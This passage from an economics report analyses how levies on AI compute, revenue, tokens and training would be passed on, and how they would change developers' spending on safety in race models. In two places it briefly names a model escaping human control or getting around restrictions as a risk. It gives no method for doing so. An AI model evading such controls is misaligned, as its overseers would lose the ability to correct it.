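| Chip factories are already full | 0.2 | $200 (20%) | $800 | 1.6% |
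| Chipmakers have time to change capacity | 4 | $833 (83%) | $167 | 6.7% |

A compute levy might fall mainly on chipmakers at first, and later on AI companies and their users. It would do little to reduce computing until chipmakers passed the cost on to buyers. In theory, who bears the cost does not depend on whether the government bills the chipmaker or the buyer. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) extends that principle to markets with little competition.

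Nvidia could afford to pay a levy. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of about 67%. Much of that income is probably economic rent, so a levy could take a large part of it before Nvidia would rather not sell. Supply also seems slow to expand. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Commitments that large suggest Nvidia has to reserve production well in advance.

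High profits don't guarantee that Nvidia would absorb the levy, though. If it now charges less than customers would pay, and rations chips among them, it could add the whole levy to the price and still sell every chip. Nvidia expects rising costs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, from about 75% to 71–72% next quarter. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these costs have also led the company to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that follows. A levy might likewise reduce margins first and raise prices later.

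A levy on frontier training alone would fall on developers almost immediately, even if chip factories were full, because the owners of the chips could rent them to someone else. Suppose frontier training uses a tenth of all chips, and every kind of user has a demand elasticity of 0.8. The elasticity of supply to frontier training is then:

(0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) / 0.1 = 9.2

Developers would bear 92% of a levy on compute for frontier training. If the levy added 10% to the price of compute, they would use about 7% less for frontier training, and other users would use most of the chips they gave up. A levy on all compute would reduce frontier training by only 1.6% in the same circumstances. Advocates of a training levy therefore have less reason than advocates of a general compute tax to worry that chipmakers will absorb it.

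Workers could also bear some of the burden. Albrecht argues that when investors can easily invest elsewhere, a tax on capital such as data centers reduces investment, and wages fall because workers have less equipment. Choi and Connell's argument implies that the effect on wages depends on whether AI makes those workers more productive or replaces them.

### Revenue, token and training levies under market power

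The formula assumes that no seller can set its own price, but only a few developers sell the most capable models. Suppose an AI company has no rivals and can sell Q units of its service at P = 10 − Q dollars each. Its revenue is 10Q − Q², so one more unit adds 10 − 2Q dollars. The company increases its sales until this added revenue equals the cost of supplying another unit.

If an extra unit costs nothing to supply, the company sells 5 units at $5 each. After a 20% levy on revenue, it keeps 0.8 × (10 − 2Q) from an extra unit, where Q is the number of units sold. That amount still reaches zero at 5 units, so the company keeps its price and output the same and pays the whole levy out of profit.

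If another unit costs $4 to supply, the company sells 3 units at $7 without a levy. With the 20% levy, it sells until the revenue it keeps from another unit equals that cost, or 0.8 × (10 − 2Q) = 4, which gives 2.5 units at $7.50.

| Levy | Sales if an extra unit costs nothing | Sales if an extra unit costs $4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 units at $5 | 3 units at $7 |
| 20% of revenue | 5 units at $5 | 2.5 units at $7.50 |
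| $1 per unit | 4.5 units at $5.50 | 2.5 units at $7.50 |
| $5 on training the model | 5 units at $5 | 3 units at $7 |

In this model, a revenue levy at rate t has the same effect on the company's price as raising its unit cost from c to c / (1 − t). A 20% levy acts like an increase in unit cost from $4 to $5, but a unit cost of zero stays at zero. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) gives a similar example. If Facebook earned $3 billion from British advertisers at no extra cost, a 2% tax would take $60 million and give Facebook no reason to change its prices.

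At the earlier figures of $2 for 10¹⁸ operations and two operations per parameter, an AI model with 100 billion parameters uses about 40 cents' worth of compute to process a million tokens. If the developer sells those tokens for $2, a 3% revenue levy has the same effect on the price as a 1.2-cent increase in cost. With straight-line demand, as in the example, a monopolist passes on half of any cost increase, so the price would rise by about 0.6 cents, or 0.3%. A fixed levy of 6 cents per million tokens would initially raise as much money but increase the price by 3 cents, five times as much.

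The percentage taxes that Casar and Irwin and colleagues propose might therefore barely reduce AI use if developers have a lot of market power. That would suit a tax meant to take a share of developers' profits, but not one meant to reduce dependence on AI. In a fully competitive market, the two forms of tax have nearly the same effect because the price is already close to the cost.

#### Why a training levy doesn't raise the later price

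A developer pays a training levy once, however many customers it later serves. When it sets its price, the levy is in the past, so the price that brings in the most profit is the same as before. The levy can still change which model the developer builds. Suppose it is choosing between two models:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings after running costs | $7 billion | $4.5 billion |
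| Cost of training | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit without a levy | $4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Profit with a levy of half the training cost | $2.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Profit with a levy of four times the training cost | −$8 billion | −$0.5 billion |

The developer would build only the small model under the lower levy and neither model under the higher one. Users would bear the lower levy by getting a less capable product instead of paying a higher price. A revenue levy can have this effect too. If both models cost nothing to run, a 25% revenue levy would leave a profit of $2.25 billion on the large one and about $2.4 billion on the small one. *The Economics of the Digital Services Tax* (2019) similarly argues that the quality of online services will suffer if such taxes spread.

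A training levy can also raise prices by driving out competitors. Suppose two companies share the earlier market, where an extra unit costs $4. If each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each sells 2 units at $6 and earns $4. With a $5 levy on training, neither could cover the levy if both stayed in the market. If one did not train a model, the other would sell 3 units at $7 and have $4 left after the levy. Buyers would pay $1 more per unit, even though the levy had no direct effect on the remaining company's price.

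### Buchanan's objection to charging the full harm

The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a monopolist already produces too little, because it holds back output to keep the price high, so a levy equal to the harm can reduce output too far. Suppose the company whose units cost $4 each also causes $4 of harm per unit.

| Levy per unit | Units sold | Value to buyers minus running cost | Harm | Net benefit |
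|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3 | $13.50 | $12 | $1.50 |
| $2 | 2 | $10 | $8 | $2 |
| $4 | 1 | $5.50 | $4 | $1.50 |

The best output is 2 units, where the last buyer values the service at $8, which equals its running cost plus the harm. A $2 levy achieves this because the monopolist's markup already reduces use as much as another $2 levy would. A levy equal to the full harm leaves society no better off than no levy. If each unit did only $3 of harm, the monopolist would already be selling the right amount, and any levy would make things worse.

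Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* describes the main reply, from Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann, who argued in 1984 that the gains from correcting pollution would probably be much larger than the losses from market power. Meredith Fowlie, Mar Reguant and Stephen Ryan tested the two positions with a model of the US cement industry, which has few competitors in each region. When a ton of carbon did $45 of harm, the best tax was only $15 a ton in inland markets and $5 on the coasts, where a higher tax would also have shifted production to foreign plants that polluted as much.

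Market power mattered nearly as much for British soft drinks. In *Optimal sin taxation and market power*, O'Connell and Smith estimate that a government that ignored it would tax sugary drinks at 12 pence per 10 ounces, when the most efficient rate is 4.2 pence. On average, about half of a drink's price was markup over the cost of supplying another one. Accounting for market power lowers the most efficient tax if the harmful product has a higher markup than the products people switch to. This could be true of an AI levy if people switched from an expensive frontier model to an open-weight model that many companies host at close to cost.

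Buchanan's objection matters most for moderately harmful uses of AI. In the earlier example, the harm from scam emails was 100 times the price of the tokens, so subtracting a markup would hardly change the levy. The objection is also about restricting sales, and does not show that developers train too few frontier models. Although a monopolist may serve too few customers, competing labs may race ahead faster than is good even for themselves, as in Gan's model.

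### What happened with digital services taxes

Economists disagreed about whether companies would pass on European digital services taxes. The zero-cost example suggests they wouldn't. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Services Taxes (DSTs)* predicts that the taxes will work like an excise tax on services that businesses buy. Jane Gravelle, an economist at the Service, says companies generally pass such taxes on to customers.

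Evidence from Amazon supports Gravelle. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026) finds that in most of the countries studied, Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax. Sellers then passed most of the increase on to shoppers.

The 2025 version of *Navigating the Amazon* compares Amazon's published fees for storing, packing and delivering other companies' goods with those in Germany, which had no such tax, from December 2017 to February 2022. Fees rose by about 2.5% in France and 2.4% in Spain, where the tax was 3%. In Britain they rose by 6.8%, although the tax was only 2%, so other costs may also have been rising there. The 1.6% increase in Italy was too small to distinguish from chance.

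For the second step, Langenmayr and Muddasani compared Amazon's prices with those of outside companies that sold the same product, used Amazon's warehouses and paid the higher fees. Amazon's own retail sales are exempt from the tax. In Britain, France and Spain, shoppers paid between 1.1 and 2.7 times what Amazon owed in tax, though rounding and changes in other fees may explain part of the excess. French and Spanish laws limit price changes for new books, and book prices there did not rise. This makes it more likely that the tax caused the increases for other products.

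Prices can rise by more than a tax even when sellers don't round them up. If buyers always cut their purchases by 2% when the price rises 1%, a monopolist charges twice its cost, so a $1 levy per unit adds $2 to the price. The shape of the demand curve therefore matters as much as the number of competitors, and nobody has measured it well for AI.

Amazon's warehouse business is also a poor comparison for AI. Each parcel costs money to store and deliver, so a revenue tax gives Amazon a clear reason to raise its fees. AI companies' costs per request are probably lower relative to price, so the tax would give them less reason to raise prices. EconoFact adds that companies may respond strategically to a new tax. They could hold prices down to win political goodwill, or raise them conspicuously to turn voters against the tax.

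The Amazon study is discouraging for governments that want to tax large technology companies' profits. But Langenmayr and Muddasani point out that the tax may still succeed if its aim is to make online marketplaces less attractive compared with ordinary shops. A corrective levy on use likewise works by making the taxed product less attractive. A $2 monthly levy on a homework chatbot may lead some students to write more of their own essays if it raises the subscription from $20 to $22, but it gives them no reason to do so if it comes out of the developer's profit.

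Passing the cost of a levy on to customers helps only when their decisions cause the harm. A chip levy meant to discourage large training runs has to raise the developer's costs, but the developer doesn't have to pass them on to its users.

### Small developers and open-weight projects

Revenue levies are hardest on companies with low margins. A 3% levy takes 5% of the profit of a company that keeps 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, but 30% of the profit of one that keeps 10 cents. Cole's *Taxing the Matchmakers* gives a hypothetical example from online travel in which a 3% digital services tax amounts to about 39% of the companies' combined income. An AI start-up may be unable to raise its price if a larger rival absorbs the levy.

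Because a revenue levy is charged at each stage of a supply chain, it would also favor large developers that build their own applications. If a start-up earns $10 million from a legal research tool and spends $6 million of it on another developer's model, a 3% levy would collect $300,000 from the start-up and $180,000 from the developer. If the developer sold the same tool itself, the total would be $300,000 instead of $480,000.

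A revenue threshold can protect small companies from direct charges. France, Italy and Spain apply their digital services taxes only to groups with worldwide revenue above €750 million, and five companies paid about 90% of Britain's. A start-up below the threshold would owe nothing but would still pay more for tokens if its supplier passed on the levy.

Faivre and Cen are fairly optimistic about how small companies would fare. They note that a tax on electricity rises roughly with a company's size, and that even small firms can often comply with a new tax without hiring a compliance team, because they already file returns. Compliance is easier for taxes on electricity and revenue, which appear on ordinary bills and accounts, than for taxes on tokens or training operations.

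A training levy with an allowance of 10²⁵ operations would exempt most small developers, but it could stop them from becoming large ones. At $10 per 10¹⁸ operations, a developer would owe $900 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations. An established developer could pay this from current sales, while a start-up would have to raise the money from investors before it had a model to sell. Established developers would also have models they had trained before the levy began. A revenue levy is easier on a new company in this respect, because the company owes nothing until customers pay.

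Open-weight projects give their models away, so they can't recover a levy by raising the model's price. If a foundation spends $50 million on training a model to give away, it has to cover a $25 million levy with donors' money or train a smaller model. A company that releases free models to attract customers for its cloud service might recover the cost through that service. Whether discouraging these projects is a loss depends on how dangerous the models are.

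A levy on all compute could raise prices more for users of open-weight models than for users of closed ones. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition keeps their prices close to their costs, and they would pass on almost all of the levy. A developer with a popular closed model might absorb half of it. The levy could then push customers from open models toward closed ones, even if both used the same amount of compute.

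### Poorer users

If companies add $5 a month to every AI subscription to cover a levy, the $60 a year is 0.3% of a $20,000 income and 0.03% of a $200,000 income. A percentage tax takes less from someone with a cheaper plan. If a fixed charge per token covered free chatbots, companies couldn't pass it on through the price, so they would probably limit free use. That would most hurt people who can't afford a subscription.

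*Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019) examines this objection for products such as cigarettes and sugary drinks. It finds that the best tax is higher when buyers respond strongly to the price, and higher still when poorer buyers respond more than others. If poorer users keep buying as much as before, the levy costs them money and prevents little harm. The argument fits AI only partly, because taxes on sugary drinks are also meant to protect buyers from harming themselves, while a levy that reduces AI fraud may protect poor people who have never used a chatbot.

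Concern for the poor can also justify a higher tax. O'Connell and Smith find that poorer households drink more sugary drinks, but that most of the profits lost to the tax would have gone to richer households or foreigners. The effect on profits is larger, and raises the best tax from 4.2 pence to 6 pence. Most countries import their AI from American companies, so a government that cared mainly about its own residents would have a similar reason to tax AI services at a higher rate.

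A government could return the revenue to households in equal payments. If a levy costs a rich household $300 a year in higher prices and a poor one $60, and each gets $180 back, the poor household gains $120 and still saves money by using less AI. This works only within the country that collects the levy. If a United States tax on chips raised prices for chatbot users in Argentina, the refunds would still go to Americans. Under Irwin and colleagues' token tax, Argentina would have the money to compensate its own users.

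## What each levy does to spending on safety

A flat levy on compute or revenue doesn't reward developers for being careful, but it can change how much they spend on safety. It affects how much compute they buy, how much they gain by beating their rivals, and how large their losses from a disaster would be relative to that gain. The same levy can make models safer or more dangerous, depending on how safety and performance interact.

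### A race in which compute buys performance or safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that compete for a single prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes it less likely to cause a disaster. A developer's expected payoff is:

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − rX

- u is the payoff, measured in units of the prize.
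- σ is the probability that no developer causes a disaster.
- q is this developer's chance of winning, which equals its share of all developers' performance.
- d is what a disaster would cost this developer.
- r is the price of a unit of compute.
- X is the total compute the developer buys.

Suppose the prize is $100 billion and two equal developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, so σ is 81%. If a disaster would cost each of them $20 billion and each spends $9 billion on compute, each developer's expected payoff is $40.5 billion − $3.8 billion − $9 billion, or $27.7 billion. The formula leaves out harm to outsiders, so a company that could lose only its own assets has a small d no matter how many people a disaster would kill.

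Two more formulas describe what compute buys:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p is the compute spent on performance, and X_s is the compute spent on safety. Performance is p, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly each improves with more compute. If both exponents are 0.5, four times the compute doubles the result. A 1% gain in performance lowers s by about θ%, so θ measures how much performance undermines safety.

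Putting the first formula into the second gives:

s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Cutting compute therefore improves the odds only if θ exceeds α/β. The developer does less safety work, but it also builds a less capable model that is easier to make safe.

With α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. If θ is 1.5, halving all compute multiplies the odds by (1/2)^(−0.25), a 19% improvement. If θ is 0.5, it multiplies them by (1/2)^0.25, a 16% reduction. A developer that started at 90% would move to about 91.5% in the first case and 88.3% in the second.

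When compute costs more, developers buy less of both kinds, so the same condition determines whether a compute levy makes them safer. They also change the mix, because a developer that is already safer gains less from further safety work. With two equal developers, this shift weakens the levy's effect but doesn't reverse it.

Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the full model algebraically, so they had a computer find each developer's best response to the others and repeat the process until no developer wanted to change its choice. They checked each claim at many parameter values and describe the claims as robust observations, not strict mathematical results.

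#### Cheaper compute for some developers

An allowance for small training runs gives smaller developers cheaper compute than the leaders get. Jensen and colleagues find that this can be dangerous when performance strongly undermines safety. The discount brings the weaker developer closer to the leader, which gives both more reason to cut corners on safety. The same discount does less damage if it goes to the stronger developer, and at high values of θ no discount is best.

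A very large discount for one developer has the opposite effect. If its compute is cheap enough, its rivals can hardly compete, and it can win while spending heavily on safety. This result assumes a fixed prize. A developer that also wanted better AI for its own sake, or wanted it sooner, would have less reason to slow down once it was far ahead.

### How firmly the result stands

Calculating the effect of a compute levy from this model requires knowing θ, α and β. Jensen and colleagues support their formula for safety with experiments from 2021 and 2022, but they acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They cite Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who found that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve similarly as they get larger. This finding is some evidence about ordinary bad answers, but not about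 a model escaping human control.

Newer models also rest on assumptions about how effective safety work is. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that accidents become rarer as developers collect more safety training data, following the kind of curve researchers have found for AI performance. Tsoy applies this to errors such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies catastrophe and assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, while the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety.

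The value of θ may differ between harms. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a case where θ could be low or even negative, because customers are unlikely to buy a car that performs well but isn't safe. For loss of control, θ is more likely to be high, since a more capable model is better at getting around restrictions. If so, a compute levy could lead developers to take more care to prevent catastrophes and less to prevent everyday errors.

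Jensen and colleagues also assume that no developer enters or leaves the race, although a levy of several times the price of compute could easily drive some out. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend a larger part of it on speed and risk rises. A levy that drove out a competitor might therefore improve safety even if θ were low.

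A levy's effect on the firms that remain also depends on how many there are. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a cutoff. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few firms, more resources may improve safety because each firm has enough to work on safety as well as capability. A levy that takes resources away could then increase the risk. Frontier AI has few firms, but the cutoff depends on how valuable and how dangerous AGI would be, so the number of firms alone doesn't show whether the industry is below it.

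Making a disaster worse for a firm may not persuade it to leave the race to AGI. Dziuda points out that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This can keep firms racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that choose when to stop development permanently. Competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would, and they may go much further if each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. A levy on training would require developers to report their training runs, and if officials published those reports promptly, they might shorten that delay. This possible benefit of an input levy does not depend on its rate.

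### Levies on revenue and profit

Jensen and colleagues consider only the price of compute. The extension of their model to other levies below is this report's own.

Suppose the government takes a share τ of the winner's revenue, and the whole prize is revenue. The payoff becomes:

u = (1 − τ)σq − (1 − σ)d − rX

Dividing every term by 1 − τ doesn't change which choice is best for the developer, and it gives:

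u / (1 − τ) = σq − (1 − σ) × d / (1 − τ) − r / (1 − τ) × X

This is the original formula with both r and d multiplied by 1 / (1 − τ). With a 20% levy, that factor is 1.25, so the developer behaves as though compute were 25% more expensive and its loss from a disaster were 25% larger, because both are now larger relative to what it can win.

A levy on profit works differently if developers can deduct the cost of compute. Assume the government also refunds the same share of any loss, which economists call full loss offset, but that developers can't deduct the cost of a disaster. The payoff is then:

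u = (1 − τ)(σq − rX) − (1 − σ)d

Dividing by 1 − τ now changes only d, the cost of a disaster. A 20% profit levy raises that cost by 25% relative to the prize and leaves the relative cost of compute unchanged. If developers could deduct the cost of a disaster too, the levy would shrink every term equally and wouldn't affect their decisions.

The table shows the effect of each levy in an example with two equal developers and α = β = 0.5. Before any levy, each has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster would cost it a fifth of the prize.

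| Levy | What changes | Odds of avoiding disaster if θ = 1.5 | Odds if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on compute | r rises 25% | Up 3% | Down 4% |
| 20% on profit | d counts 25% more | Up 4% | Up 3% |
| 20% on revenue | Both | Up 7% | Down 1% |

The changes are small. The largest raises a developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 90.6%. The revenue levy also brings in roughly four times as much as the compute levy, so developers pay much more for its better result at θ = 1.5.

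The revenue levy has a better effect on safety when developers have more to lose. If θ is 0.5 and a disaster would cost each developer more than about two-fifths of the prize, the levy makes developers safer, because the greater weight they give to disaster more than offsets the loss of compute. If a developer expects limited liability to protect it from almost all the cost, d is close to zero and the levy affects safety in nearly the same way as a higher price for compute.

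Real taxes on profit probably fall between the last two rows of the table. Most governments don't pay companies for their losses, though they often let them deduct past losses from later profits. That doesn't help a developer that loses the race and never makes a profit. Because it might lose, a developer expects to recover only part of the tax value of its compute spending, which makes compute somewhat more expensive relative to the prize.

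The comparison also assumes that winning produces taxable revenue. A developer might want the most capable model mainly to design the next one, or its founders might want the influence that comes with it. A revenue or profit levy doesn't reduce those benefits, so it would have less effect on the race, while a compute levy would still make every operation more expensive.

#### Safety as a fixed cost

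A deployment levy can also reduce spending on everyday safety by reducing sales. In Tsoy's model, companies build products on another developer's AI and bear the cost of the AI's mistakes. A company pays for safety training once and can use the result in every answer it sells, so the training is worth more the more the company sells.

Suppose a travel company can spend $900,000 on training that prevents an average of one cent of accident costs per answer. If it sells 100 million answers, the training saves $1 million and is worthwhile. If a token tax reduces sales to 85 million, the training saves only $850,000 and the company skips it. Total harm might still fall, because the company sells 15 million fewer answers, but each answer is riskier without the training. Tsoy notes that a charge per token raises a company's cost for each additional sale, while a flat subscription doesn't. A levy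 charged as a fixed annual fee would therefore avoid this effect.

Tsoy also finds that the developer of the underlying model may invest too little in safety even without a levy, because its safety work benefits every company that uses the model and it can't collect the full value through its fees. This is a reason to support the developer's safety work in particular.

### Exempting safety work

A government could exempt the compute that developers use for safety. In the extended model with θ = 0.5, a 25% levy on all compute makes the odds of avoiding disaster 4% worse, but the same levy on performance compute alone makes them 4% better. At θ = 1.5, the exemption raises the improvement from 3% to 9%. With the exemption, the levy raises safety whenever θ is positive, so officials wouldn't have to know whether θ exceeds α/β.

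A tax credit would reward safety spending directly and could accompany any levy, including one on revenue. A credit worth 20% of the cost of safety compute improves the odds by 6% at θ = 1.5 and 8% at θ = 0.5. The credit would need to be refundable, meaning the government pays it even to a company that owes less tax than the credit is worth. Otherwise a start-up with no sales yet would get nothing.

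A discount on safety work at every company doesn't give one developer an advantage in performance, but general support for developers that seem responsible can. Jensen and colleagues find that giving cheaper compute to a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival can backfire, because the rival may cut corners on safety to keep up and the responsible developer may not be able to make up for it.

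#### What counts as safety

If a levy exempted compute used for safety work, developers would have a reason to relabel other work as safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an estimate for one week at one company. At that share, a developer that spent $10 billion on research compute would owe $2.35 billion under a 25% levy. If it labeled 20% as safety work instead, it would owe $2 billion, saving $350 million without making anything safer.

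Much of the work has both purposes. One method that Tsoy counts as safety training uses people's ratings of a model's answers to teach it how to respond. This can make a chatbot less toxic, but it also makes the chatbot more pleasant and useful, so a developer would do a good deal of it without a tax break. Research on why a model makes mistakes can also help its developer build a stronger one.

Gan's results suggest that this overlap deserves more of officials' attention than the question of how productive safety research is. In Gan's model, a regulator must set how a lab divides its compute before knowing how well safety research works. If safety work doesn't also advance capability, the regulator's chosen rule leaves the risk of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than it would be under a rule chosen with full knowledge. If safety work may advance capability, the difference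 can reach 5.9 points in the main case. That case assumes that officials can see how the lab uses its compute, so a tax office would face a harder problem.

Current records would make a tax exemption difficult to check. Gan points out that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool, not by type of work. Anthropic's 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels. However, Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems to monitor measurements such as how it allocates compute. If other developers did the same, a government could limit the exemption to work that outsiders had verified, as it could with a rebate for audited safety.

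#### Where the extra compute comes from

A developer that does more safety work must buy more compute or take it from its customers or from capability research. An input levy on training encourages the developer to take it from capability research, by making that research more expensive, while a deployment levy encourages it to take compute from customers, by making them less profitable to serve.

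Gan compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, but does not model taxes or prices. In the main scenario, a lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety, and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. These numbers are partly assumptions and partly judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the lab raises the safety share to 14.8% by serving customers less, the risk falls to 57.7%.

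Taking compute from research also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. Whether it is better to take compute from research or from customers depends largely on whether customers could use the compute freed when the lab finishes its research. If they couldn't, cutting research to 40.7% and raising safety to 14.3% would lower the risk to 54.8%, with the same loss to customers. If they could use all of it, they would lose more from the delay, and taking the compute from them now would be better.

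Research is the better source in either case if it uses more than about 64% of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for paying customers. That figure includes free users, so research alone may have used less than 64%. The figure still gives some support for combining a levy on frontier training with an exemption for safety work, rather than relying on a deployment levy.

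Timing also matters, because safety knowledge gained early protects a lab for longer. In Gan's scenario, a lab could devote 25.8% of its compute to safety at first and return to 5% after about a third of the progress in capability. This would cut the risk to 52.1% at the same cost to customers as the steady 14.8%. A safety credit could also start high and shrink later, though the best timetable would depend on when the dangerous period began.

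Most of the risk may remain if developers keep racing, even when they use a large share of their compute for safety. In Gan's companion model of competing labs, requiring each lab to use 25% of its compute for safety lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%, while a common rule that makes all the labs slow down lowers it to 4.1%. The exact figures depend on the scenario, but the gap suggests that tax breaks for safety research should not be treated as a substitute for slowing frontier training.

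### What happened when Europe taxed bank borrowing

Governments have already tried using a levy to make companies take fewer risks. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many European countries taxed bank borrowing, because a bank that relies heavily on borrowed money can fail after a fairly small loss. They wanted banks to rely more on equity, the money shareholders have at stake.

In *Can taxes tame the banks?* (2015), Devereux, Johannesen and Vella compared more than 2,700 European banks from 2004 to 2012. By the end of that period, 14 of the 27 European Union countries had adopted a bank levy. They focused on the 11 levies that fell on bank liabilities. Banks subject to these levies increased their equity but also bought riskier assets.

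The international banking rules called the Basel rules help explain why. They require a bank to hold a minimum amount of capital for its assets, and riskier assets count for more. Suppose a bank has €5 of equity and €100 of assets that count as €50 after adjusting for risk, so its capital ratio is 10%. If the levy leads it to raise its equity to €6, the ratio rises to 12%. The bank can then make riskier loans and still meet the minimum. If those loans raise its risk-adjusted assets to about €54.50, the ratio falls to 11%, and half the improvement is gone.

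Devereux and colleagues estimate that something similar happened in practice. Banks' capital ratios rose by about 0.9 percentage points, but riskier assets offset around half of the reduction in risk from borrowing. When the analysis allows for separate shocks in each region, riskier assets offset the whole reduction. Evidence outside the Basel measures is consistent with this. The share prices of banks facing a levy became less volatile, which suggests lower overall risk, but those banks also wrote off more loans.

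The levies worked worst at the banks where they mattered most, those that were already risky. These banks increased the risk of their assets more than safer banks did, and their total risk changed little or not at all. The study's theory suggests that banks expecting a government rescue have less reason to reduce their risk. The 2015 manuscript of *Can taxes tame the banks?* says the levies reduced the average bank's risk, but the abstract of the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2019 says only that "any reduction in total risk" was concentrated among banks that posed little threat.

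An AI developer could respond to a compute levy in much the same way. Suppose a regulator allows a model's release if its overall risk is below a limit. A developer that trained a smaller model to save tax could then test less, or let the model send emails and run code without human approval, and still stay under the limit. The levy would reduce the risk from scale but increase the risk from deployment.

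AI developers might not trade one danger for another as precisely as banks do. A bank can quickly buy a riskier loan, and the Basel rules assign a number to its risk, but AI developers have no agreed measure of total risk. However, a less precise rule also makes such trades harder to detect. Devereux and colleagues suggest adjusting the levy for the riskiness of a bank's assets. An AI levy could similarly charge more for a model that its developer releases openly or connects to sensitive systems, instead of depending on training compute alone.

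### Using the revenue for safety research

A government could also spend the revenue on safety research. All developers could use the results, so public money could support work that no single developer has enough reason to fund. In the race model, the research would raise A, the productivity of safety work.

Developers would probably respond to public research by doing somewhat less safety work themselves. In the example with two equal developers, a 10% rise in A improves the odds of avoiding disaster by only 5% if θ is 1.5 and 7% if θ is 0.5. The rest of the gain disappears because each developer moves some effort from safety to performance. Public research still makes both developers safer, but a government that ignored this response would overestimate the benefit.

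Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, argues for spending far more. If people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years, provided that the spending worked. Jones's full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases examined, without counting the welfare of future generations.

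One percent of US GDP is more than $300 billion. Nvidia's latest quarterly sales of $115.8 billion come to about $463 billion a year, so a 10% tax on them would raise $46 billion if sales didn't fall. Raising $300 billion would take a rate of about 65%. Even $46 billion could pay for a great deal of research, but skilled people may be scarcer than money. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI experts. A sudden increase in public funding could bid up researchers' pay or draw them away from AI companies' safety teams.

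Earmarking a levy's revenue for safety by law doesn't guarantee that total spending on safety will rise by the same amount. If a legislature already gives safety research $1 billion a year and then earmarks $2 billion from a levy, it could move the original $1 billion to roads. Among the European bank levies, Germany's went into a fund for dealing with failing banks, while Britain's wasn't tied to any particular spending.

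The research budget would also depend on the activity that the levy is meant to discourage. If a developer decided not to train a dangerous model because of a $10 billion levy, the government would collect nothing from it. Officials who relied on the money might prefer a rate low enough to keep developers training. Faivre and Cen see a tax on AI as a steady source of money for oversight, and a small charge on revenue suits that purpose better than a levy high enough to stop frontier training runs. A government could avoid the conflict by funding safety research from general taxation and setting the levy according to harm alone.

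The government could also use the revenue to enter the race to AGI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome under some conditions. It would offer a safer route to AGI, and private developers might become more cautious in response. But the project would need large amounts of compute, so a levy on compute would raise its costs too unless the government exempted it.
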